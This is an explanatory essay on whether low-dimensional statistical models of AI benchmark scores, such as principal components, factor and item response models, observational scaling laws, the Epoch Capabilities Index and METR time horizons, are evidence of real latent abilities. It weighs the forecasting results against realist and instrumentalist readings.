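# Predictive Success of Low-Dimensional Capability Models as Evidence for Latent Abilities

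## What a latent ability is and how it is estimated from test scores

A latent ability is a capacity that researchers cannot observe directly but infer from test performance. Human intelligence is the oldest example. Psychologists see only people's answers to questions, and many attribute the pattern in those answers to something that people have in different amounts. Researchers now apply the same reasoning to AI models, especially large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word by training on enormous amounts of text.

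The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare AI models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, complains that researchers often report benchmark results as though they were capabilities. An AI model can score well on a mathematics benchmark because its training data included the questions, or badly because the answer key contains mistakes. Somebody who wants help with a tax return cares whether the model can do mathematics, not how it scored on the benchmark.

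A few numbers per AI model, extracted from its results on some benchmarks, are often enough to predict its results on others. A statistical model that makes predictions this way is called low-dimensional. The few numbers are frequently estimates of latent variables, which are unobserved quantities in the statistical model that analysts infer from the scores. It is not settled whether the success of these predictions is evidence that AI models have underlying abilities that cause their scores, or only that the numbers summarize the scores well.

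### Scores that rise and fall together

All the techniques start from a score table, with one row per AI model and one column per benchmark or question. Here is an invented one, in per cent correct:

| AI model | Mathematics | Coding | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| B | 45 | 35 | 55 |
| C | 40 | 55 | 65 |
| D | 70 | 60 | 75 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 70 |

AI models that do well in one column tend to do well in the others. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures the strength of this tendency. It is 0.88 between mathematics and coding, and 0.86 for each of the other two pairs. There are exceptions (D reads better than E), but the tendency is strong enough to make a forecast. If a sixth AI model scored 60 on mathematics, a straight line fitted to the five known cases would predict a reading score of about 66. A forecast from only five cases is unreliable, but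 the principle is the same with a hundred.

The human version of this observation goes back to 1904, when Spearman's *General Intelligence* compared children's schoolwork with the sharpness of their senses. At one preparatory school, he had six measures for 22 boys who took music lessons: their standing in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to tell close tones apart, and a ranking of their musical talent. All fifteen correlations between these measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 for pitch and music to 0.83 for classics and French. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw, in varying degrees, on "some common fundamental Function". He added that the idea needed far more corroboration, and he left open what the function might be.

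Part of Spearman's argument depended on a correction for measurement error. Noisy tests correlate less strongly than the things they measure, so he divided the raw correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. A measure's reliability is its correlation with a repeat of itself. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot at numbered bands on a target. Both aimed at the same series of numbers, so the corrected correlation should have been 1. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52, but the man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and the woman's at 0.36. The corrected correlation was therefore 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), or about 1.00.

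The arithmetic in this experiment works, but Spearman already knew that there was a series of numbers behind the hits, because he had chosen it. With the school data, he was trying to find out whether anything comparable was behind the boys' marks.

### Principal components: adding the scores up

The most direct way to boil a score table down is to compute a principal component: a weighted sum of the observed scores, chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible. The analyst first rescales every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Then comes a search for weights w₁, w₂, w₃, with squares that sum to 1, which make the total

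C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

vary as much as it can from one AI model to the next. Linear algebra supplies the answer (it is the leading eigenvector of the correlation matrix). For the invented table the weights come to about 0.58, 0.58 and 0.57, so the first component is practically a plain average of the rescaled scores, and it captures 91 per cent of their total variance. A second component captures as much as possible of the remainder while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on until nothing is left.

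*Factor Models* (Shalizi, 2016) points out that principal component analysis is purely algebraic. It uses no hypothesis about where the scores came from, and even a table of random numbers has principal components. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) argues that a component cannot cause the scores because it is just a conveniently weighted total of them. Borsboom was criticizing personality research, where people extract five components from questionnaire scores and then describe them as biological tendencies with causal powers.

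### Factor models: scores as effects

A factor model turns the relation around. Each score is now a weighted sum of latent variables plus an error specific to that test:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one AI model's scores, f is the list of its values on the latent variables (the factors), L contains the weights (the loadings), and e contains the errors. The errors cover everything specific to one test, including real skills that no other test in the set requires.

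Borsboom illustrates the change of direction with two examples in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Researchers calculate a person's socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood. A raise improves that status, but nobody thinks the status caused the raise. Dominance, a personality trait, is supposed to work the other way, so that people agree with statements like "I would make a good military leader" because they are dominant. A principal component is like socioeconomic status in that it is calculated from the scores, while a factor, like dominance, is supposed to cause them.

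The reversal has consequences that an analyst can calculate. Take a single factor with variance 1, and let three tests, also with variance 1, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Assume that the errors are unrelated to the factor and to each other. The first two scores are then

x₁ = 0.9f + e₁ and x₂ = 0.8f + e₂.

If each standardized test score is a loading times a shared standardized factor, plus an independent error, the correlation between two tests is the average product of their scores over many test-takers. Every term containing an error averages to zero, so two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A third test with a loading of 0.7 correlates with the first at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and with the second at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The factor accounts for 0.9² = 81 per cent of the variance of the first test, and error accounts for the other 19 per cent.

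The correlations disappear among test-takers with the same value of f, because only the unrelated errors still vary. This property is called local independence. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden treat it as the basic statistical idea of the field. They describe latent variable analysis as a search for variables that make the observed correlations vanish when held fixed.

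With three tests, a one-factor model is hard to refute because it has three loadings to fit three correlations. A fourth test makes it easier to refute. Four tests can be split into two pairs in three ways. If every correlation is the product of two loadings, multiplying the correlations of the two pairs must give the same result for each split. For Spearman's four school subjects, the products are 0.83 × 0.64 = 0.53, 0.78 × 0.67 = 0.52 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47. These are close but not equal, and a sample of 22 boys is too small to show whether the difference matters.

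Components and factors often look alike in practice, which is one reason people confuse them. The textbook chapter *Constructs, Components, and Factor models*, from the Personality Project website, compares them on a correlation table built from one factor with six loadings, ranging from 0.9 down to 0.4. The factor model recovers all six exactly. The first principal component gives 0.88, 0.83 and 0.77 for the top three, which are close to the true values, but 0.50 for the last, where the true value is 0.40. The results differ because a component has to account for all the variance in the table, including the part unique to each test, while a factor has to account only for what the tests have in common.

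We know that a table built from a factor contains one, but we don't know this about a real table of test scores, and two mathematical results give reason for caution. The first concerns the general factor, a single latent variable on which every test in a battery depends positively. *Factor Models in Statistics* explains that if all the correlations between tests are positive and we choose to use a factor model, a general factor must exist mathematically. Finding one therefore adds nothing to the observation that the correlations are positive. The claim that one factor is enough to account for the correlations goes further, and it can be false.

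The other result, which Borsboom takes from the statistician David Bartholomew, is that a model with one continuous factor implies the same pattern of means, variances and correlations as a model with two types of test-taker. So a good fit doesn't even establish that the latent variable is a matter of degree.

### Item response models: abilities and questions on one scale

Factor models suit scores that vary continuously. For single questions, which an AI model gets right or wrong, analysts generally turn to an item response model. This gives the chance of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The common two-parameter version is

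P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

θ is the ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply that probability rises as ability increases.

If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.5, a test-taker with ability 1 has a σ(1.5), or 82 per cent, chance of answering correctly, and one with ability −1 has a σ(−1.5), or 18 per cent, chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 62 and 38 per cent, so the question separates the two test-takers much less well. Low discrimination can be a sign of a faulty question. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted this model to the results of 102 language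 models and found that many of the low-discrimination questions had wrong answers in the key.

To estimate abilities from a table of right and wrong answers, the analyst looks for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the table as probable as possible. The formula gives the probability of each answer, and local independence allows these probabilities to be multiplied to get the probability of the whole table. Suppose two questions have equal discrimination and difficulties of −1 and 1, and an AI model gets the easy one right and the hard one wrong. The ability that makes these answers most probable is 0, halfway between the two difficulties. Once the questions' difficulties and discriminations are known, a new model's ability can be estimated from its answers alone. Hofmann and colleagues estimate the abilities of new language models this way, but also use prior assumptions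 about which abilities are likely.

Borsboom treats factor models and item response models as members of one family. Both use a linear function of the latent variable, which gives the expected score in a factor model and the logarithm of the odds of success in an item response model. A good fit to either kind of model does not show that there is an ability. Borsboom cites a 1978 demonstration in which people tossed coins and the analyst scored the tosses as answers. Although nobody has an ability to toss heads, the results perfectly fit the Rasch model, the item response model in which all questions have equal discrimination.

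It is also unclear whether the 82 per cent describes one AI model or a population of them. If it describes one model, that model would answer the question correctly 82 times in a hundred when asked repeatedly under the same conditions. If it describes a population, 82 per cent of all AI models with ability 1 answer the question correctly, and some of them might do so every time while others never do. The table of answers would look the same either way. Borsboom and colleagues note that the assumption linking the two readings can't be tested in people, because testing it would require wiping someone's memory between attempts.

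### Two readings and three claims

Borsboom and colleagues ask whether a latent variable refers to a real entity or a useful fiction. Philosophers of science have long argued over the same question about electrons and other things too small to see. Scientific realism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes it, is the view that we should believe in what our best theories describe, including the parts nobody can observe. Applied to score tables, realism is the view that the latent variables of a successful model stand for real abilities that help cause the scores. Instrumentalism is the view that these variables are tools for summarizing and predicting scores, and that their success doesn't commit us to believing anything more. Older instrumentalists also denied that talk of unobservable things has any literal meaning, but instrumentalism doesn't require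 that claim.

The usual argument from successful prediction to realism is inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) illustrates it with the discovery of Neptune. Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Two astronomers, Adams and Leverrier, independently proposed that an unseen planet would explain this better than a failure of Newton's theory, and the planet was observed soon afterwards. The inference can fail because it picks the best of the explanations that somebody has thought of. If the true one is not among them, the winner is what the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls the best of a bad lot. Astronomers could also check for Neptune with a telescope, but so far there is no comparable way to observe latent abilities.

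"AI models have latent abilities" can mean several things of very different strength, and it helps to arrange them as a ladder.

The predictive claim is the weakest: a few dimensions can predict scores on new tests. In the invented table, this means that the mathematics column predicts the reading column fairly well and would do the same for further columns. Because the claim is only about scores, it requires nothing more than a principal component, and an instrumentalist can fully accept it.

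The stronger, common-cause claim is that the scores correlate because they depend on a shared ability that varies between AI models. On this view, E beats A on all three benchmarks because E has more of an ability that mathematics, coding and reading all require. Interpreting a factor model literally means accepting this claim. It can be false even if the predictive claim is true, since scores may correlate for other reasons.

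The inner-ability claim, at the top, is that each AI model has the ability as a unified property that produces that model's performance. This claim would still be meaningful if E were the only AI model in the world. Correlations between test scores have to be computed across several AI models, so a table that compares many of them supports the claim only indirectly, if at all. Borsboom and colleagues defend the inference to a common cause of differences between people but reject the further inference to a cause within each person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can cause something only if it is a cause within the individual. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2017), Borsboom replied that the objection clarifies what causal relations in latent variable models involve and shows how strong the assumptions behind them are.

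Realists and instrumentalists can both stand on the bottom rung. Their dispute is about how far up the ladder success in forecasting carries us.

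## Observational scaling laws and what they forecast

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested the predictive claim in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They reduced the benchmark scores of 77 language models to three numbers each and used those numbers to forecast how stronger models would do on other tasks. They call the method an observational scaling law because it uses the scores of existing models, while an ordinary scaling law usually requires training new ones.

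### The cost of an ordinary scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates an AI model's performance to the resources used to train it. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* describes scaling laws as a way to estimate the loss of a resource-intensive model by training models that need fewer resources. Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The resource is often compute, the number of arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate of compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training text). Meta's Llama-2-7B has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations.

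In the simplest version, the logarithm of the error E falls along a straight line as the logarithm of compute C rises:

log E ≈ b log C + a

The researcher trains several small models, fits a and b, and extends the line to a model size nobody has trained yet. Accuracy on a task can't go below 0 or above 1, so the researcher replaces the straight line with σ, the S-shaped function from item response models.

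However, a and b hold for only one task and one family, meaning a set of models built to the same recipe at different sizes. Estimating them well takes many models. Researchers trained 104 for *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, but public families typically offer three to five sizes. When Ruan and colleagues tried to extrapolate from single families, Qwen1.5 and OPT, two of the larger families, each gave an accurate forecast on one task and a poor one on another.

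Pooling model families gives more data, but the same compute produces very different results under different training recipes. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, used more than three times as much training compute as Yi-6B, but it scored 31 per cent on MMLU while Yi-6B scored 64. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25 per cent.

### Three linked equations

Ruan and colleagues get round this by putting something between compute and task performance. They suppose that each AI model has a short list of capabilities, S, and that three relations hold:

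1. Bᵢ ≈ γᵢ · S
2. S ≈ θ_f log C + ν_f
3. Y ≈ σ(β · S + α)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. In the first equation, a model's score on standard benchmark i is a weighted sum of its capabilities. The second describes a single family f, in which each capability changes in a straight line with log compute. Families may differ in their slopes θ_f and starting levels ν_f, so one recipe can turn compute into capability more efficiently than another. The third gives the accuracy Y on some new task. (The full version has one more parameter, to allow for a floor on the score, but it made no difference in most of the fits.)

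The method's riskiest assumption is in the third equation, which has no f. Two AI models with the same S should therefore do equally well on the new task, whoever built them and whatever their size.

To find S, the researchers computed principal components from the scores of 77 base models (models without later training to follow instructions) from 21 families on eight benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The researchers centred each benchmark's scores but didn't rescale them, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores had more influence on the components. The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, captured nearly 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97 per cent. The second component emphasizes mathematics and programming, and the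 third mainly programming.

The paper describes S as a space of capabilities, but its estimates of S are weighted sums of observed scores. Ruan and colleagues count this as an advantage because they don't have to estimate a latent variable for each family. In Borsboom's terms, the S they calculate resembles socioeconomic status more than dominance.

Their evidence for the second equation is uneven. Within each family they examined, a straight line in log compute accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation in the first component, but some families have only three models, and three points often lie close to a line. The fit is less consistent for the other components. In Pythia, a family of eight models, the line accounts for at least 98 per cent of the variation in both the second and third components. In Qwen1.5, which has seven models, it accounts for 8 per cent of the variation in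 the second and 4 per cent in the third.

Fortunately for the forecasts, they don't need the second equation. Its use is in converting the results into a more intuitive unit. Substituting it into the third equation shows that, within one family, β · S + α should be a straight line in log compute, w log C + b. The researchers fitted w and b to the three Llama-2 models, then solved for the compute at which that line reaches any other model's value:

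log C̄ = (β · S + α − b) / w

C̄ is the model's Llama-2-equivalent compute, the amount that Llama-2's recipe would need to match it on the task in question.

### One forecast in numbers

GSM8K is a benchmark of school mathematics problems in words. AI models do better on it with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt includes worked examples and the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Ruan and colleagues published a formula for this task, with the three components written out as weights on seven benchmarks. They left GSM8K itself out of the inputs. Here is the calculation for Qwen1.5-72B, which was too large to be among the models they used for fitting:

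| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.772 | 5.03 | 3.883 |
| ARC-C (science questions) | 0.659 | 2.04 | 1.344 |
| HellaSwag (completing sentences) | 0.860 | −0.10 | −0.086 |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 0.830 | 0.96 | 0.797 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.596 | 1.75 | 1.043 |
| XWinograd (several languages) | 0.826 | −2.39 | −1.974 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.451 | 2.58 | 1.164 |

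The products add up to 6.17. Adding the constant, −4.77, gives 1.40, and σ(1.40) is 0.80, so Qwen1.5-72B is forecast to solve about 80 per cent of the problems.

For this task w is 2.04 and b is −5.53, with compute in units of 10²¹ operations. The equivalent compute is 10 to the power (1.40 + 5.53) / 2.04, or about 2,500 units (2.5 × 10²⁴ operations). The developers actually used about half that, so by this measure their recipe was roughly twice as efficient as Llama-2's. For Phi-2, a small model trained partly on machine-written text, the same calculation gives more than 50 times its actual training compute. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the Phi models look so efficient because their training compute excludes the compute used to generate that text.

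Individual weights don't support strong conclusions. This formula gives XWinograd, a multilingual benchmark, a negative weight for predicting mathematics performance, while a chart in the same paper gives it a positive weight for the same task. When benchmarks correlate this strongly, quite different sets of weights can produce nearly the same forecasts.

### Fitting on weak models and testing on strong ones

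The researchers divided the 77 models by training compute. They fitted their formulas to the 47 models that had used no more compute than Llama-2-7B and tested them on the 30 that had used more. They computed the components from the first group alone, so that no information about the stronger models could leak into the formulas. As a baseline, they pooled the model families and fitted similar curves to training compute alone.

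The table below gives the square root of their error measure, the mean squared error. This square root is in percentage points and can be read as a typical error. The last two columns come from the updated results, which include AI models released after the paper.

| Task | Compute alone | Three components | Compute alone, updated | Three components, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 | 11 | 6 |
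| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 | 35 | 10 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought with five samples | 19 | 7 | 21 | 8 |

Earlier researchers had called the first four tasks emergent. Small AI models score near chance on them and larger ones abruptly do well, so the jump seemed impossible to predict from small models' results. Ruan and colleagues argue that a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump if you have only five models spread over a huge range of compute. Dozens of models fill in the gaps. Ruan and colleagues could often forecast where performance would rise sharply from models that were only slightly better than chance.

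The arithmetic results, however, depend on the cutoff. At the usual cutoff, many of the weaker models already subtracted and multiplied almost perfectly, so the researchers made the forecasts harder by lowering it to a quarter of its normal level and dropping GSM8K from the inputs. At the usual cutoff, compute alone predicted subtraction better than the components did, with an error of about 5 points compared with 18, although the components did better on the other three arithmetic tasks they tried. When the researchers varied the cutoff systematically for the four emergent tasks, three components had much lower overall error than compute or model size in seven of eight comparisons.

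The forecasts clearly failed on a task that involves transliterating into the International Phonetic Alphabet. They missed by about 31 points, and a curve based only on model size did about as well. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skills this task requires. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the three numbers are less general than the word "capability" implies.

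Forecasts for both 3-digit subtraction and chain-of-thought problems were most accurate with three components. One component captures most of the variance in the score table, but a formula based on it alone missed by 60 points on subtraction, far worse than a formula based on compute. Adding a second component didn't help, a third cut the error to 13 points, and a fourth raised it to 22. On chain-of-thought problems, the errors with one to four components were 14, 9, 7 and 17 points. So a component that adds little to a summary of the old benchmarks can determine whether a forecast about a new task is accurate.

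### Forecasting the benefit of a prompting technique

Chain-of-thought prompting helps some AI models much more than others, and researchers had described this benefit, too, as appearing only at scale. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to GSM8K scores with direct answers and another to scores with chain of thought. The gap between the curves is the forecast benefit. For Llama-2-7B, the curves give about 6 per cent with direct answers and 16 per cent with chain of thought, a gain of 10 points. For Llama-2-70B, which has ten times as many parameters and was not used to fit the curves, they give 17 and 60 per cent, so the forecast gain is more than 40 points.

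Another technique is self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and the most common answer counts. Its forecast benefit grows much more slowly. A developer could have made both forecasts from the weaker models, before running the techniques on a large one.

### Agents and GPT-4

Ruan and colleagues also forecast the performance of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many rounds of action. They repeated the procedure with models trained to follow instructions, using two collections of agent tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the training compute of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so there was no compute-based forecast to compare against. An observational scaling law could still cover these models because it needs only their benchmark scores.

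The researchers held out the top tenth of the models on each benchmark. The test cases were therefore GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, all well ahead of the models used for fitting. The predictions were typically off by about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. This accuracy for GPT-4 is surprising because the predictions were based on tests without any agent tasks. Programming received the largest weight in both formulas.

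Still, these tests held out only one or two models. The AgentBoard error rises to 14 points with one component instead of three, and is 13 points with four. When the researchers held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts followed the trend but were somewhat too low.

### The preregistered forecasts

Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because three gave the best results across most of their experiments, so the held-out models had some influence on the method. When they published the paper in May 2024, they preregistered the fitted formulas and promised to test them, without refitting, on later models, which could not have influenced the method.

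By 1 September 2024, the researchers had collected 20 such models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2-72B and Gemma 2. The forecasts remained accurate on the emergent tasks. On GSM8K with direct answers they were "a bit off", in the researchers' words, but still closer than forecasts from compute. Most of the errors grew only a little, as the updated columns in the table above show. The researchers did not test the agent formulas on new models in this update.

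The researchers preregistered a set of formulas, but they still had to run each new model on the standard benchmarks to get a forecast. This does test whether the relation between old and new tasks holds in later models, but not whether anyone can predict how good the next model will be.

The update also covered three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). The forecasts typically missed by about 3, 5 and 4 points respectively, compared with 5, 11 and 16 for forecasts based on compute. These results are weaker evidence than the preregistered ones because the researchers fitted new curves for them and chose which benchmarks to include. They left out two benchmarks on which open models barely beat chance and one that was too easy to predict.

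### Sloth and a statistical objection

A developer deciding whether to pay for a larger AI model needs a forecast before training it, when it has no benchmark scores at all. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, designed a scaling law for this situation. In their version, each skill of a model with s parameters and t training tokens is

skill = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

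Each family has its own starting level α_f for each skill, but all families share the same slopes. One small model is therefore enough to estimate a new family's starting levels, and the skills of its larger models can then be predicted using the shared slopes. As in a factor model, benchmark scores depend on weighted sums of the skills, with an allowance for guessing.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 families. They hid all but the smallest model of a family and forecast the scores of the rest. Sloth often beat the alternatives, including a version of the component method that first forecasts the components from compute. Its errors were also similar to or lower than those of a variant that gives every benchmark a separate skill. This comparison is more informative because it shows that reducing the 12 benchmarks to a few shared dimensions lost little or no accuracy.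 The researchers called their three dimensions reasoning, knowledge and instruction following, and said these names were subjective. When the model had a fourth dimension, the instruction-following interpretation no longer worked.

In December 2025, a group including some of the same researchers published *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025). They object that Ruan and colleagues' approach has a separate scaling coefficient for every pairing of family and benchmark, which in their view makes the model hard to interpret and causes it to fit poorly and predict weakly. They also criticize Sloth because nobody had proved that its estimates approach the true values as data accumulate. Their own model treats each family's starting levels as random draws from a common distribution. They prove that its estimates converge as the number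 of families grows, and they can attach a margin of error to each forecast.

The complaint about coefficients is fair when the method is used to forecast an untrained model from its compute, but it does not apply to the forecasts in the table above. With 21 families and eight benchmarks, a separate slope and intercept for every pairing would mean estimating 336 coefficients. The second of Ruan and colleagues' equations needs three slopes and three intercepts per family, or 126 in total, which is still a lot to estimate from 77 models. Sloth's formula would need 72. The forecasts in the table use the third equation, which has three weights and a constant for each task, and these four numbers are the same for all families.

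### The forecasts that need explaining

These results are from 2024 and concern AI models that are now several generations old, and some of them are weak tests of a theory. The agent forecasts are based on too few models to be strong evidence by themselves. The results that are harder to explain away are those in which a formula fitted to weak models also worked for much stronger ones, including some released after its publication. The formula contained no information about who built a model, how large it was or how much compute it had used. A realist can say that it worked because the old and new tasks draw on the same abilities. An instrumentalist who rejects that explanation needs another one for why the relation between the tasks lasted.

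A single general ability would not have produced these forecasts, since using only one component gave poor results on several tasks and far worse ones on subtraction. Realists, who take the dimensions to be real abilities, also have to explain what the third dimension is and why all three together helped so little in forecasting performance on the phonetic alphabet task.

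## Item response models and the single capability scale

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses one number per AI model, whereas Ruan and colleagues needed three for their best forecasts. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the item response model to whole benchmarks instead of individual questions, so that AI models and benchmarks share one scale.

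They had a practical reason for this, since an ordinary principal component analysis needs a full table of scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, which fills less than a fifth of the table. The best AI models reach nearly full marks on most benchmarks within months or years, so AI models from different years have often been tested on different benchmarks.

### One formula for every score

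The formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, the counterpart of a question's discrimination.

On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score σ(3 × (1.60 − 2.0)) = σ(−1.2), or about 23 per cent, and GPT-5 should score σ(3 × (2.65 − 2.0)) = σ(1.95), or about 88 per cent. With a slope of 1, the scores would be about 40 and 66 per cent.

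The researchers start with only the scores. They choose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This means fitting 253 numbers to 1,324 scores.

Two AI models with no benchmark in common can be compared using other AI models' scores. Suppose X took only an easy test and Y took only a hard one. If several other AI models took both, their scores show how much harder the second test is, which is enough to place X and Y on one scale. Ho and colleagues kept only AI models with at least four scores so that there would be enough of this overlap. They concede that a single number can't fully capture what an AI model can do, and chose it because it was the simplest thing to try.

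The formula matches the scores fairly well. R², the share of the variation in scores that it accounts for, averages 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. But the formula was fitted to these same scores, so this is weaker evidence than Ruan and colleagues' forecasts for stronger AI models.

Some of the misses have a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models fell short and Gemini models did better than predicted. (Another Epoch analysis of nearly the same data found a second component along these lines.)

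Ho and colleagues also checked whether developers had inflated their models' estimated capabilities by training for the benchmarks they advertise. They made separate estimates from benchmarks that the leading developers had cited in public and from benchmarks that none of them had cited. Estimates from the cited benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, which is two or three months of progress at the recent rate. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a gap that large about a fifth of the time, so the difference is not clear evidence of inflation.

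### From capability to hours of work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by how long people take to do the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The tasks mostly involve software. METR fits an S-shaped curve, as Ho and colleagues do, but it uses the logarithm of the time people needed as the measure of difficulty instead of having to estimate it.

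METR's tasks were not among the 38 benchmarks, so they offered a test of the scale on something new. Ho and colleagues took about 60 per cent of the AI models in METR's data, fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tried the line on the rest. R² was 0.85. The resulting formula, in minutes, is

horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

The horizon therefore doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability. The table shows the results of both formulas for some of the published capabilities, using the invented benchmark above.

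| AI model | Capability | Expected score on the invented benchmark | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 23% | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 33% | 7 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 57% | 23 minutes |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 70% | 46 minutes |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 82% | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 88% | 3.0 hours |

Most single benchmarks predicted horizons less accurately than the general scale did. Of the 38, only 18 had enough AI models in common with METR's data to be tested, and their median R² was 0.62. Like most of METR's suite, SWE-Bench Verified consists of software work, yet its R² was negative, so guessing the average horizon for every AI model would have been more accurate. Six benchmarks did better than the general scale, but each had 13 or fewer data points.

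Strikingly, a general index beat a test with such similar content. A realist would expect this if one ability lies behind both the benchmarks and METR's tasks. But an average of many noisy tests is usually steadier than any one of them, whatever the tests measure. The index was also tested on only about ten AI models.

### The mapping in 2026

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of the scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. Epoch has since changed the fitting method, mainly to get better margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

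The mapping has had a mixed record with newer AI models. In December 2025 Epoch used the index to predict several horizons, and Aigazine reported a forecast of 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR's figure was 4 hours 50 minutes, as its researcher David Rein discussed in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The forecast was too low by almost one doubling, or 4 to 5 points on the index.

In spring 2026 two analysts tried to predict the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. Barry's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the index, which adds the company's internal benchmarks, and fitted a line with an R² above 0.99 that predicted 40 hours. Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) fitted a similar line to 14 AI models, with an R² of 0.977, and predicted about 16 hours. Both lines fit the earlier data almost perfectly, yet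 their predictions differed by a factor of 2.5. METR could hardly test which was closer, because its longest task took people 30 hours and very few took more than 16.

METR has since added harder tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizons of public AI models at up to 27 hours. That month Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced a record index score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is 24 points above GPT-5, or 4.8 doublings at the earlier rate of five points per doubling. Starting from GPT-5's 3 hours in the table, the mapping implies a horizon of about 84 hours. If Fable 5.2's horizon is close to METR's maximum, this estimate is about three times too high.

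The growth rates agree much better, possibly because METR's horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so 4.8 doublings in 15 months means one every 3.1 months, and METR reports one about every 3.6 months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), examines METR's assumption that it knows exactly how long each task takes a person. Some of these times are based on only a few attempts, or on an estimate when nobody succeeded. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. An error common to all tasks would only shift the constant in the mapping. But if the people who timed the new tasks were faster or slower than those who timed the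 old ones, horizons from the two sets wouldn't be comparable.

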